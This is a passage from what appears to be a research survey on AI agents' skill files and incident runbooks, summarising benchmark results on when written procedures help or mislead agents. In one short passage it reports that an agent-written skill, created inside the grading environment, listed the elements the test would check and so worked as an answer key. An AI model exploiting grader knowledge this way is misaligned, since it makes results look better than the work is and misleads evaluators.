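In one example, an agent had to speed up a website's slow checkout page so that it responded within 800 milliseconds while still calling an outside service. Without a skill, the agent's version responded in 7 milliseconds but failed a test that checked whether it called the service. With the records of earlier attempts, the agent's version called the service but took 915 milliseconds. The skill contained advice to start independent requests at the same time and each dependent request as soon as its data arrived.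 With that advice, the agent got the time down to about 712 milliseconds and passed every test.

A competent web programmer would know this technique, and GPT-5.3-Codex surely did too. The skill helped by bringing it up when the agent needed it. Woo and colleagues' sentence of guidance may have worked similarly on some models that could retry but seldom did.

The study's design partly explains why so few skills supplied knowledge. Its skills came from the agent's own earlier runs, so they could contain little beyond what the agent could have found out by itself. The curated skills in *SkillsBench* came from people, and some of them, such as the one for flood risk, supplied facts or methods that the agents weren't using. So we can't conclude from the 4.5% that skills in general seldom work by adding knowledge.

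The judge had a separate label for cases where a skill warned of a pitfall and the agent then avoided it, which is the mechanism closest to a documented error. Jiang and colleagues don't report this label's share, but the two shares they do report leave at most 29.8% of cases for it. The true share may be far lower, because that remainder also includes skills that the agent didn't use and skills that made the run worse. An agent that follows a reliable procedure may never encounter the pitfall, so it wouldn't need the warning.

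A short list of steps didn't produce the benefit. On 26 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of runs with no help and 47.7% with a brief plan derived from the task's instructions. Its success rate rose to 59.2% when a template derived from earlier runs instructed it to define tests first, and to 79.2% when it had a skill distilled from five successful runs. The brief plan may not have helped because it contained nothing learned from trying the task.

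### Skills made from failures

Engineers often write documentation after something has gone wrong, but failures alone may not be enough to write a useful skill. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, skills distilled from five failed runs did worse than no skill in all six comparisons.

| Agent and benchmark | No skill | Five failures | One success, four failures | Five successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
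| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 51.6% | 71.0% | 75.5% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 43.0% | 58.2% | 74.5% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 69.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 41.0% | 60.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 46.2% | 56.9% | 66.9% |

Replacing one of the five failures with a success brought every result above the no-skill rate, though one by less than a point. Adding more successes didn't always help. Two intermediate mixtures for Gemini on Terminal-Bench Pro fell below the no-skill rate again.

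A likely explanation is that failed runs show what goes wrong but not what works. The template requires a fix for each failure and a list of steps. A model given only failed runs has to guess the fixes, and it may take the steps from those runs. The agent then receives these guesses in the same format as tested instructions, and presumably relies on them just as much. If this is right, an entry with an untested fix can be worse than no entry, although Jiang and colleagues did not test the fixes separately from the steps.

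The writer also needs to be told which runs failed. When Jiang and colleagues withheld this information, skills made only from successes usually got slightly worse with Codex, but skills made from both successes and failures got much worse. For Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2, skills made from three successes and two failures led to success in 74.6% of runs when the writer was given the outcomes and 40.0% when it wasn't, which is 10 points below the rate with no skill. This is a problem for agents that learn from their own work, since they may have no way to test whether an earlier job succeeded.

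### Skills an agent writes for itself

*SkillsBench* tested skills that agents wrote for themselves before they had any experience of the task. In the latest version, one session read the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a second session then attempted the task with only those skills. Compared with having no skills, these skills lowered success by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Curated skills raised success by 18 to 25 points for the same agents.

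Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs to find out why. GPT-5.5 and Gemini often never opened the skills, so the skills' content can't explain the results of those runs. In some runs with Claude, writing the skill took up effort that should have gone into the task. The comparison therefore doesn't measure only the quality of self-written advice.

Some of the advice was wrong. In one task, the agent had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and included a script with a conversion factor of 1,000. In both audited runs, the agent ran the script without questioning it and reported a mass wrong by three orders of magnitude, although every other step was correct. The curated skill for the same task warned against assuming millimetres. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test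 to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the units were evidently open to interpretation. But the self-written skill treated them as settled, which left the agent no reason to check.

The clearest success for self-written skills was also misleading. In a task about a visually unstable web page, the agent wrote the skill during the first session, inside the environment where the benchmark would grade the work. The file listed the components at fault and the elements the test would check, so it worked as an answer key for that one task.

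### When the agent has to find the skill

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) observes that the evidence on skills comes almost entirely from agents that receive the right skill and have no memory of earlier work. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) relaxed the first condition step by step, using 84 *SkillsBench* tasks and a collection of 34,198 real skills. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

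| What the agent had | Tasks passed | Gain over no skills |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them | 55.4% | 20.0 points |
| Curated skills, loading left to the agent | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| The same, mixed with other skills | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| Skills it found itself, curated ones in the collection | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| Skills it found itself, curated ones removed | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| No skills | 35.4% | |

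In the second row, the agent opened all the right skills in only 49% of runs, even though they were already in its environment. This fell to 31% when other skills were mixed in. When skills had to be searched for, even the best search method put only 65.5% of the curated skills among its first five results, compared with 26.6% for keyword search alone.

Most of the benefit was gone by the last setting, where nobody had written a skill for the task. Claude opened a skill in only 16% of those runs. Two other models did slightly worse with skills available than without them (19.8% against 21.8% for Kimi K2.5, and 19.7% against 20.5% for Qwen3.5). Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models more easily, but the differences are small and there were only three runs per task.

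Opening the right skill file doesn't guarantee that it will help. When the models could choose whether to open curated skills, Kimi did so in 86% of runs and Claude in 62%, but Kimi passed fewer tasks. Explicitly telling Kimi to load the skills made almost no difference to its results.

Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills usually isn't the main obstacle, which seems to contradict this. But they place only the relevant skills in the task's environment, and count an agent as having used them if it opens any one. They also test newer models.

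Jiang and colleagues report a stranger result. They let agents choose from pools of 5 to 100 skills, and the share of the skills used that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3% as the pool grew. Success didn't fall with it, moving from 36.4% to 39.3%. The way they measured use may explain much of this. Each pool in their search test seems to contain one right skill. If an agent opens everything in a pool of $k$ skills in a share $R$ of its runs, and nothing in the others, the average precision is

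$$P = \frac{R}{k}.$$

Gemini's runs included the right skill about two-thirds of the time, so this formula predicts a precision of 13% for 5 skills and 0.7% for 100. The measured values were 16.9% and 0.7%. Gemini was probably looking through the whole folder, and the measure counted every skill it looked at as used. The low precision therefore doesn't show that Gemini followed 99 wrong procedures.

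Skills written for other tasks can still help if the agent adapts them first. Liu and colleagues let agents explore the task and rewrite the skills they had found before making their final attempt. This recovered much of the lost performance when the original skills were reasonably relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2, which has no curated skills, searching and rewriting raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. Some of the gain may have come from the time the agent spent exploring the task while rewriting.

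An agent sees the short description at the top of a skill file before deciding whether to read the rest, so the description affects whether the agent finds the file. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, tested 20,000 public skills and found that a search retrieved those with valid descriptions more reliably. A skill's author who knows the procedure well may describe the solution ("configure the retry policy"), while an agent that runs into the problem would search for the symptom.

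### When the skill is wrong

Public skill files often violate their own authoring guides. Of 138,133 public files that Zhang and Chen checked, 91.8% had at least one defect. Many of the files seemed to come from a single task or conversation, although their authors shared them as reusable. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, found that over 99% of real skill files breached recommended practice and that such faults seldom disappear when authors revise the files. Because nearly every file fails these checks, we can't use them to identify which files will mislead an agent.

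*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of faulty skills. It examined 575 skills and found 1,182 contradictions between their instructions, scripts and settings, affecting more than 64% of the skills. Three models then attempted 49 tasks with no skill, with the original faulty skill, or with a corrected version. Comparing the faulty and corrected versions isolates the effect of the fault, because the rest of the skill stays the same. The harm depended on whether the agent reached the faulty part and what it did afterwards, not only on the number of contradictions. The misnamed filter in Dip and colleagues' API documentation fits this pattern, since most runs gave a wrong count until the harness reported the name as an error.

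Relevant skills can do more damage than irrelevant ones, since an agent has less reason to ignore them. Dong and colleagues collected 125 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed a task with one skill but passed it with another skill or with none. Few of the skills behind these failures were obviously off-topic. In 86 cases, the skill led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. In another 24, the agent put its output in the wrong place, and 13 involved a mismatch with the software environment.

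These cases can't be used to estimate how often skills cause failures, because Dong and colleagues searched for failures and used public skills to produce more of them. In 87 of the 125 cases, the successful run used a different skill, so those cases show that one skill did worse than another but not whether it did worse than no skill. A second run with the same skill might also have turned out differently.

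Skills can also waste effort without causing a failure. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases where the agent passed the task but used at least twice as much time or text as in the comparison run. In 67 of these, the main reason was excessive checking. For example, a skill might recommend running a project's full test suite, and the agent would then run it after a small change that needed only one test. The risk of excessive checking makes it harder to defend against bad skills by adding more checks to them.

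None of these studies follows a skill that was correct when written and later became outdated, but the wrong skills they examine show how an outdated one could mislead. Suppose a team writes a skill for the monthly river averages, with steps for downloading the data, counting the rows and computing the means. It works until July, when the service moves the gauge downstream but keeps the station number. The steps still run, and the row count is still right. An agent without the skill might have read the station's page and noticed the new location, but an agent with the skill has less reason to read that page because it already has the station number.

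A skill file's author could prevent this by recording the gauge's coordinates and adding a precondition that the agent compare them with the current ones. But the author would have to realise that the procedure depends on the gauge's position, which is easy to overlook when the gauge has never moved.

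## How runbooks are matched to incidents, and what they cannot cover

Companies that run large online services wrote procedures for handling failures, called runbooks, long before agents existed. When an alert goes off, the engineer on call opens the runbook for it and works through the steps. An agent can take over much of this work, but somebody or something has to pick the right runbook, and some incidents have none. Even an agent that follows runbooks perfectly can do badly if it often gets the wrong one or meets failures nobody has written up.

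### From the alert to the runbook

*StepFly* (Mao, Li et al., 2025) describes a runbook, which Microsoft calls a troubleshooting guide, that its engineers use when the availability of a large service drops. After a monitoring system raises the alert, the engineer fills in 11 values from the incident report in a 51-line query, then runs it on the service's logs to find the most common type of exception. If the exception is on a list of known issues, the diagnosis ends there. If not, the engineer checks whether somebody deployed new code just before the drop and whether the exception comes from a file that changed. If both are true, the remedy is to undo the deployment. Otherwise, the engineer compares the service's availability over time with that of a service it depends on. If the two fell together, the ticket goes to the other service's team. If they didn't, the runbook ends without a conclusion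 and a person investigates.

This guide was evidently not meant to cover every incident, but it covers the common case well. The other service was the cause in about 73% of the incidents for which engineers used the guide.

The simplest way for an engineer or agent to find the right runbook is to follow a fixed link. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a team at Amazon Web Services that requires every automated alarm to link to a page of triage steps. This works because the person who creates an alarm knows what sets it off. A fixed link doesn't help with tickets that customers write in their own words, so the team's agent has to search the runbooks for those.

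*Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic agent built around such a search. The software turns a description of the fault into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It compares this vector with the vector for each stored procedure's name and returns the closest few that meet a minimum similarity. If none do, a language model writes a new procedure, using existing ones as examples.

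The minimum similarity required for a match is hard to set. If it is low, an agent facing a new failure gets the procedure for some other failure, and if it is high, the agent may miss a procedure that describes the same failure in different words. No setting avoids both mistakes if some new failures resemble a stored procedure more closely than some documented failures do.

As with skill files, the search is harder still when engineers name a procedure after the cause and the agent knows only the symptom. SiriusHelper, an assistant for users of Tencent's data platform, avoids some of this difficulty by filing each procedure under symptoms such as error codes, typical log lines and users' own descriptions (Shen, Liu and colleagues, *SiriusHelper*, 2026). One entry covers an error that appears when the software can't read a piece of text as a number. The entry has a branch for each of the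 two possible causes, a column with the wrong data type and stray characters in the data.

A program can also test for the condition directly. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, SDO, that writes small programs called detectors to go with its runbooks. One detector looks for any service that refers to a configuration object that doesn't exist. When it finds one, it returns the matching runbook with the names of the service and the missing object filled in, so the match doesn't depend on how anyone words the problem. But the agent or an engineer must first have written a detector for the fault, which usually means that the fault has happened before.

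### Following a guide that fits

Microsoft's StepFly system gives the best evidence on what agents can do once they have the right guide. Engineers first revise the guide using a tool that points out unclear steps. A model then converts the guide into a graph of steps, with conditions such as "no recent deployment" on the connections between them. It also turns each log query in the guide into a small function, so that during an incident the agent supplies only the missing values instead of writing the query. When an incident arrives, a scheduler releases a step only if the graph allows it, and an agent carries out only that step.

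Mao and colleagues tested this on 80 past incidents and 15 guides, each 3 to 28 steps long. They counted a run as a success if the agent's path through the guide and its conclusion both matched the human record.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that decides each step as it goes | 71.25% | 61.25% |
| TaskWeaver, with separate planning and coding agents | 80.0% | 68.12% |
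| StepFly without the query functions | 91.88% | 73.75% |
| StepFly | 94.38% | 84.38% |

All four methods used the same revised guides, so the difference between 71% and 94% comes from the software around the model. The single agent mostly failed by stopping partway or writing a wrong query, and TaskWeaver by carrying out the wrong steps. An agent given a good remedy can therefore still lose more than 20 points through poor execution.

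The scoring favours StepFly somewhat, because an agent that found the right cause by another route would count as failing. The models are also old, and newer ones may need less help to follow the runbook.

Every test incident had a guide, and the software loaded the right one, so the tests did not compare documented failures with undocumented ones. Mao and colleagues did not test whether an agent could choose the guide, or how it would act with an unsuitable guide or none. They list writing guides for new issues as future work. The guides used in the tests were also in unusually good condition. When the researchers and engineers examined 92 of the company's guides, they concluded that most were not ready for automation. Vague or incomplete instructions made up 37.4% of the problems they found, and faulty database instructions, often queries with fixed values such as an old time range, made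 up another 27.2%. Even these 92 guides were a favourable selection, because they were in frequent use and needed only common data sources.

StepFly also only diagnoses incidents. Engineers review its conclusion before they change anything, and a run that correctly ends by calling in an engineer counts as a success, so the 94% is not a recovery rate. A prototype now runs on incidents from more than 70 teams at Microsoft. Mao and colleagues credit it with cutting the median time to mitigate an incident by about 34%, but they don't describe the comparison behind this figure.

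### When the agent isn't told the kind of fault

Flow-of-Action's original results strongly supported using written procedures. Pei and colleagues caused 90 incidents of nine kinds, such as memory stress and network delay, in a demonstration web shop. They scored each method on identifying the fault's location and type, with a small penalty for wrong answers. Using GPT-4 Turbo, Flow-of-Action averaged 64.0%, compared with 35.5% for an ordinary agent. Using the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored 54.1% with its procedures and 15.4% without them, although removing the procedures also disabled the workflow for finding and running them. The results combine incidents that matched a stored procedure with those that needed a newly written one.

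According to *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the alert in Flow-of-Action's original design already includes the fault type, for example "Network Issue", which determines the procedure used. Bi and colleagues tested the method without that hint because it would give away part of the answer. Flow-of-Action had no public code, so they rebuilt it from its paper and wrote 12 procedures modelled on the paper's examples. They collected 90 test cases from eight public datasets covering nine systems, from web shops to a bank. Each method they tested received the period of the incident, a list of components and the monitoring data, and had to name the component where the trouble began.

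Without the fault type, the agent had to write its own description of the incident before the search could begin. In 69 of the 90 cases, GPT-6 Luna, one of three mid-priced models in the main comparison, wrote a description so general that it matched a generic procedure for problems with microservices, the small programs that together make up one application. That procedure checks for abnormal metrics, then incoming requests, then traces, which record which service called which, but it does not include checking the logs.

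In one case, a web shop's inventory service lost its connection to the machines behind it, so the shopping cart's calls to inventory were refused. Inventory logged no errors because no calls were reaching it, while the cart logged many. Lines in the cart's log about refused connections to inventory rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it, which pointed to inventory as the source. Luna described the problem as a "microservice incident", got the generic procedure, and wrongly blamed the cart after a single round.

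Bi and colleagues compared Flow-of-Action and four other published agents with three simple harnesses that had no procedure for diagnosing faults. One was Codex, a coding agent that could write any program to analyse the data. Another let the model write database queries. The third called the model once, with a large package of evidence selected by fixed rules. The table shows how often each system's first answer was right.

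| Method | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68.9% | 85.6% | not run |
| Agent with database queries | 68.5% | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Single call | 60.4% | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| Flow-of-Action | 54.4% | 58.9% | 46.7% |

All three simple harnesses found the inventory fault. The agent with database queries had no procedure directing it to inventory. It first saw that the cart was failing, then searched the logs for errors and found the refused connections. It then confirmed that inventory's traffic had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.

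Flow-of-Action's accuracy with Luna also varied a great deal by kind of fault. It found 93% of faults in application code but only 41% of cases of resource saturation, where a component runs out of something like memory or processing power. An old statistical method that looks for the metric with the largest jump found 62% of the saturation cases. Bi and colleagues don't report which procedure the agent used for each kind of fault, so it is unclear whether the generic procedure caused the low accuracy on saturation. That procedure does read metrics, where saturation shows up.

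### What this says for and against runbooks

The rerun shows most clearly that when an agent is forced to follow a procedure, it can't easily recover from a wrong match. In Bi and colleagues' rebuilt version of Flow-of-Action, the program fixes about half of the model's calls in advance, and the agent can only choose among the steps of its procedures, so it can't easily look elsewhere. StepFly's results are consistent with this, because it enforces its guides even more strictly and does well, but its guides always fitted.

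Switching from Luna to Flash, a stronger model, raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points in the three simple harnesses but by only 4.5 points in Flow-of-Action. Flash guessed a specific fault type more often than Luna and used the generic procedure in only 33 cases, so better-targeted procedures apparently didn't help it much, unless many of its guesses were wrong.

However, access to the right evidence may matter more than freedom to investigate. In the single-call harness, fixed rules rather than the model choose the evidence. They select broadly, and in the inventory case they included the log line about refused connections. This harness still beat Flow-of-Action on all three models, though the lead on Luna could be chance. A runbook that collected the logs, metrics and traces before narrowing the search might have avoided the error in the inventory case.

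The rerun is weaker evidence about runbooks as companies use them. Researchers wrote the 12 procedures for microservices in general, while engineers who look after one service fill their runbooks with local details that a model is unlikely to know. Withholding the fault type also makes the test harder than some real incidents. Real alerts rarely identify the cause, but they do identify a symptom, which a company can link to a guide in advance. Bi and colleagues also tested only diagnosis, and a runbook that doesn't help find the cause might still be needed to fix it safely.

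The researchers also did not run Flow-of-Action with optional procedures, which they say would be the direct test. The generic procedure still had some use. On one of the eight datasets, Flow-of-Action beat every other method, even though Luna used the generic procedure in 10 of the 12 cases. Bi and colleagues suggest giving procedures to the model as guidance it may ignore, and do not conclude that domain knowledge is useless.

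SiriusHelper comes close to this arrangement. The agent normally looks for a written procedure first, then decides whether to continue to internal documents, the open web, or its own general knowledge. Shen and colleagues tested it on 100 difficult tickets, more than half of which lacked the error log or the failed query. It diagnosed 73% correctly with all its sources and 63% without the written procedures. Without them, it also searched more, averaging 2.1 searches per ticket instead of 1.3. The model with only some background on the platform diagnosed 54% correctly. The 10-point difference is a net change of ten tickets, and each version answered each ticket only once, so it could be partly luck. The result still suggests that written procedures help an agent that can also use other sources.

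We also can't credit the whole gain to remedies for known failures, because a procedure for one fault may contain checks that help with another. We would want to see the results split by whether each ticket had a matching procedure, but Shen and colleagues don't report them that way.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the failures an agent encounters that are documented. Each occurrence counts separately, so a team that has documented only a fifth of the known failure types may still have high coverage if those are the types that keep recurring.

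If $c$ is coverage, $r_d$ the recovery rate on documented failures and $r_u$ the rate on undocumented ones, the overall recovery rate is

$$R = c\,r_d + (1-c)\,r_u.$$

In an invented example, an agent recovers from 90% of documented failures and 30% of undocumented ones. If the documentation covers 80% of failures, the agent recovers from $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ of all failures. If it covers 50%, the agent recovers from 60%. The agent and the quality of its documentation are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the larger share of failures that nobody has written up.

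A test in which every incident has a guide sets $c$ to 1 and so measures only $r_d$. A company therefore can't predict how well its agent will do overall from a result like StepFly's alone, because it also needs to know $c$ and $r_u$. It can estimate $c$ from its own records by checking what fraction of last year's incidents had a runbook when they began. Using the current runbooks instead would make $c$ look too high, because engineers will have added entries for many of those incidents afterwards.

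The formula also shows which improvements would help most. With these numbers, ten more points of coverage raise overall recovery by six points, because each newly covered failure goes from a 30% chance of recovery to a 90% chance. If coverage is already 80%, raising the recovery rate for undocumented failures from 30% to 50% adds four points to overall recovery, because only a fifth of failures are affected. At 50% coverage, the same improvement would add ten points.

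Real rates won't stay fixed as coverage grows. Because of the selection problem, later entries probably cover rarer failures with less certain remedies, which would lower $r_d$. The failures still without an entry would then be the hardest ones, so $r_u$ might fall too. In that case, extra coverage would help less than the formula predicts from today's rates.

The agent also has to find the entry. If $m$ is the chance that it gets the right runbook when one exists, we can write

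$$r_d = m\,r_{\text{right}} + (1-m)\,r_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent recovers from 90% of failures with the right runbook and 20% with a wrong one, and that it gets the right one 70% of the time. Then $r_d$ is 69%, and with coverage of 80%, overall recovery falls from 78% to 61%. Here the wrong runbook leaves the agent worse off than no documentation would, as it probably did in the inventory case. An agent can also get a wrong runbook for an undocumented failure, which would lower $r_u$ in the same way.

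### How many failures are still to come

A team can count the failures it has seen, but coverage also depends on failures it hasn't. The statistician I. J. Good gave a way to estimate these in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), crediting the idea to Alan Turing. Biologists who catch animals in a forest face the same question, since they want to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a species they haven't caught yet. If they have caught $n$ animals, and $f_1$ species appear exactly once among them, the estimate is

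$$P(\text{next one is of a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a team has recorded 200 incidents, and 24 of them are of types that occurred only once. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is about $24/200$, or 12%.

We can see why by hiding one of the 200 incidents at random and checking whether its type appears among the other 199. The type will be missing only if no other incident shares it. This is true of 24 incidents, so the chance that the hidden one looks new is 12%. The real next incident is in nearly the same position, except that we compare it with 200 earlier incidents instead of 199.

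Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) applies the estimate to tools that look for bugs by running a program on a stream of generated inputs. Each input makes the program behave in some way, for example by running a certain part of its code, and each distinct behaviour counts as a species. If few behaviours have occurred only once, the next input is unlikely to produce a new one, which gives the tester some basis for deciding when to stop.

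Many teams write a runbook only after a failure has happened twice, and we can use the same trick to estimate how much they lose by waiting. Suppose that, besides the 24 types seen once, 15 types occurred exactly twice. If we hide any one of those 30 incidents, its type appears exactly once among the rest. So the chance that the next incident belongs to a type seen once before is about $30/200$, or 15%. A team that documents every failure after its first occurrence can expect to cover about 88% of incidents, while one that waits for the second can expect to cover about 73%. With recovery rates of 90% for documented failures and 30% for the rest, the first team's agent recovers from about 83% of failures and the second team's from about 74%.

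But the average entry for a failure seen once isn't used often. The 24 types share that 15%, so each should account for about 0.6% of future incidents, or one or two of the next 200. Whether an entry is worth writing depends on how bad the failure is and how long it took to solve the first time.

The estimate assumes that each incident is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of types. This is more plausible for a forest, or for a program that stays the same during testing, than for an online service, where engineers change the code, replace suppliers and permanently fix old causes. If a team moved to a new database last week, the record of 200 incidents is a poor guide to how the new database fails, and 12% is probably too low. The estimate is most reliable over a short period without large changes.

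Duplicate tickets bias it in the same direction. As D'Antonio and Xie note about their own records, a single outage may set off several alarms. Each alarm may become a ticket, and a type that occurred once then looks as if it occurred five times, which lowers $f_1$ and raises $n$. Records should therefore count outages rather than alarms.

The answer also depends on how finely a team divides failures into types. If a team treats all network problems as one type, new types will be rare, but a single runbook may not cover all those problems. Two incidents should count as the same type if the same written remedy would fix both. Even then, 12% is an estimate of how often an agent will lack a written remedy, not of how often the failure will be unfamiliar to the model.

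### What happens when no runbook applies

When no runbook covers an incident, the agent is in the same position as Rasmussen's operators when no stored rule fitted. The systems above handle this differently. The last step in StepFly's example guide is to call in an engineer. SiriusHelper falls back on its less specific sources. Flow-of-Action has a model write a new procedure, but like the self-written skills in *SkillsBench*, the procedure is untested when the agent follows it. Pei and colleagues show one such procedure, for input and output errors, and judge it imprecise but headed in the right direction.

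SDO first looks for a runbook that fits the incident. If none does, it guesses at the cause, works out what else would be true if the guess were right, and checks, repeating this until it has confirmed and fixed the cause. It decides whether it has finished by using general health checks, which it wrote when it first set up the application, based on a person's description of healthy operation. These checks look for symptoms such as failing requests, so they can trigger an investigation of a fault that nobody has seen before. They won't catch every quiet failure, but a person can also start an investigation by hand.

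In a few of the Amazon Web Services team's incidents, the cause was entirely new and the agent had no runbook for it. One came from a faulty internal library. The agent searched the runbooks, found a loosely related page on dependency problems, and gave advice that didn't help much. The engineer on call solved the problem by intuition. D'Antonio and Xie report that the agent contributed little beyond generic advice in such cases, but they don't say how many there were, so we can't work out a recovery rate. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, and was instructed to consult the runbooks first.

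### Turning a new failure into a documented one

After the library incident, the engineer wrote a runbook, so a second failure of that kind would be documented. Engineers often write runbooks late or not at all, because the task is easy to put off once the service works again. D'Antonio and Xie tried to speed up the writing in a study of 232 tickets over 17 weeks. One agent gave advice on new tickets throughout. After eight weeks, they added a second agent. When an engineer closed a ticket, this agent compared the steps that had solved the problem with the runbooks and suggested edits, which the engineer could accept or reject.

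The paper reports praise from the engineers and a downward trend in the time to resolve tickets, but its weekly tables don't show a clear benefit from the second agent.

| | Before suggested edits (8 weeks) | With suggested edits (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook edits | 28 | 21 |
| Edits per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |

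(The last three rows follow from the paper's weekly figures, which round days down. Its text gives 28 edits for the whole study, which is the tables' total for the first eight weeks.)

Edits per ticket fell by more than half after the agent began to suggest them. This could be a good sign if the earlier edits had filled the most obvious gaps, or the engineers could have had less time for edits because they had twice as many tickets. D'Antonio and Xie noticed that there were few edits per ticket in the busiest weeks. There was no comparison group, and the tickets in the two periods may have differed in difficulty, so the tables can't show whether the agent made things worse. The runbooks grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000 over the study, mostly in the first eight weeks.

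The engineers' review prevented a mistake when the agent proposed checking a log file that didn't exist in that system. The agent had apparently generalised from another service's runbook, and a reviewer rejected the edit. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting such an agent read its own earlier feedback, because it may treat a wrong suggestion as evidence and repeat it.

Tencent automated more of the work. When SiriusHelper can't solve a user's problem, the case becomes a ticket for an engineer, and the conversation that follows often contains the remedy. One model checks whether the ticket ended in a solution. Other models draft and edit a procedure from the ticket three times, and a reviewer accepts a version only if the drafts agree well enough on the cause. The procedure is then merged with any existing entry for the same symptom. Comparing the drafts helps filter out invented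 causes that vary between them, but it can't detect a mistake that all three share.

The first of these checks discards intermittent problems, unsolved problems and problems with only a temporary workaround. This makes the procedures more reliable, but it also carries the selection problem over into automated documentation.

Shen and colleagues estimate that the whole assistant cut the number of tickets by 20.8%, after allowing for growth in the platform's use. They don't measure how much of this came from procedures drawn from old tickets. Accuracy fell by 10 points when they removed the written procedures, but they removed the expert-written and automatic ones together.

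SDO provides the most direct measurement of what an agent gains from stored experience. After each repair, it writes a general runbook, with slots for details such as the affected service, and a detector to recognise the fault if it recurs. Across 11 open-source applications, Li and colleagues report that this memory cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%, including faults that returned with different symptoms. They also cite Google's experience that a good runbook makes human repairs about three times as fast. The 52% figure does not show whether the agent could fix a larger share of faults, or whether stored experience helps with new kinds of fault.

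An agent that writes its own runbooks needs to know which repairs worked, as the skills distilled from unlabelled runs showed. SDO uses health checks to determine this, and the part of the system that makes repairs can't loosen those checks to declare success. SDO also revises its detectors using a record of their false alarms and missed faults.

Old entries are a harder problem than new ones, because an ordinary incident review won't show that a runbook is out of date unless somebody followed it. D'Antonio and Xie did not build a way to remove outdated advice. Some of their engineers suggested that the agent regularly compare the runbooks with the current system.

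## Whether training on known failures carries over to new ones

An agent with no runbook for a failure may still be able to recover because its training covered something similar. Common errors and their fixes appear often in training text, and developers can also train an agent to recover by using runs with injected failures.

### Common fixes and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when a task is common in its training text and when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on probability. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure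 is the same.

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But o1 was still more accurate, and generated less reasoning text, when the answer or the task was probable. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the effect of probability may now be smaller.

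None of these tests involved a failing tool, but the argument suggests how an agent might go wrong with an unusual error. If the model's choice of remedy roughly follows Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{remedy} \mid \text{message}) \propto P(\text{message} \mid \text{remedy})\,P(\text{remedy}).$$

Suppose an error message is five times as likely when a certificate needs renewing as when the service needs restarting. If restarting is the right fix 20 times as often as renewing in the training text, the model will still favour restarting by four to one. A documented instruction to renew the certificate could outweigh this preference. Without one, an agent relying on its general knowledge will favour restarting even when the certificate needs renewing.

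### Three kinds of transfer

Researchers may mean quite different things when they report that recovery training "generalises". The river data illustrate three distinct kinds of transfer.

| Kind of transfer | Failures in training | Failure in the test |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | Rate limits on a weather service | A rate limit on the river service |
| New combination | Rate limits and cut-off files, in separate runs | A rate limit, then a cut-off file when the retry succeeds |
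| New kind | Rate limits and cut-off files | A gauge that has moved but kept its station number |

A new instance of a known failure needs the same response in a different setting. A new combination needs two responses the agent has already learned, so we can estimate its recovery rate from the rates for each failure alone. If an agent recovers from 90% of rate limits and 60% of cut-off files, it should recover from about 54% of cases with both, provided the two recoveries are independent. A much lower figure would mean the combination adds its own difficulty. A new kind of failure may need a response that none of the agent's training examples contained.

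A failure that researchers leave out of recovery training may still appear many times in the ordinary text the model was trained on. Experiments that leave out failures this way can therefore show whether recovery training carries over to other kinds of failure, but not whether it helps with novel edge cases.

### Learning from written recoveries

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained agents on examples of recovery and also gave them a list of remedies to consult. They started from an existing taxonomy with seven classes of error:

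- calling a tool that doesn't exist
- giving a missing or invalid argument
- making a call that fails
- getting an incomplete result
- getting an invalid result
- reasoning wrongly between calls
- mishandling an earlier error

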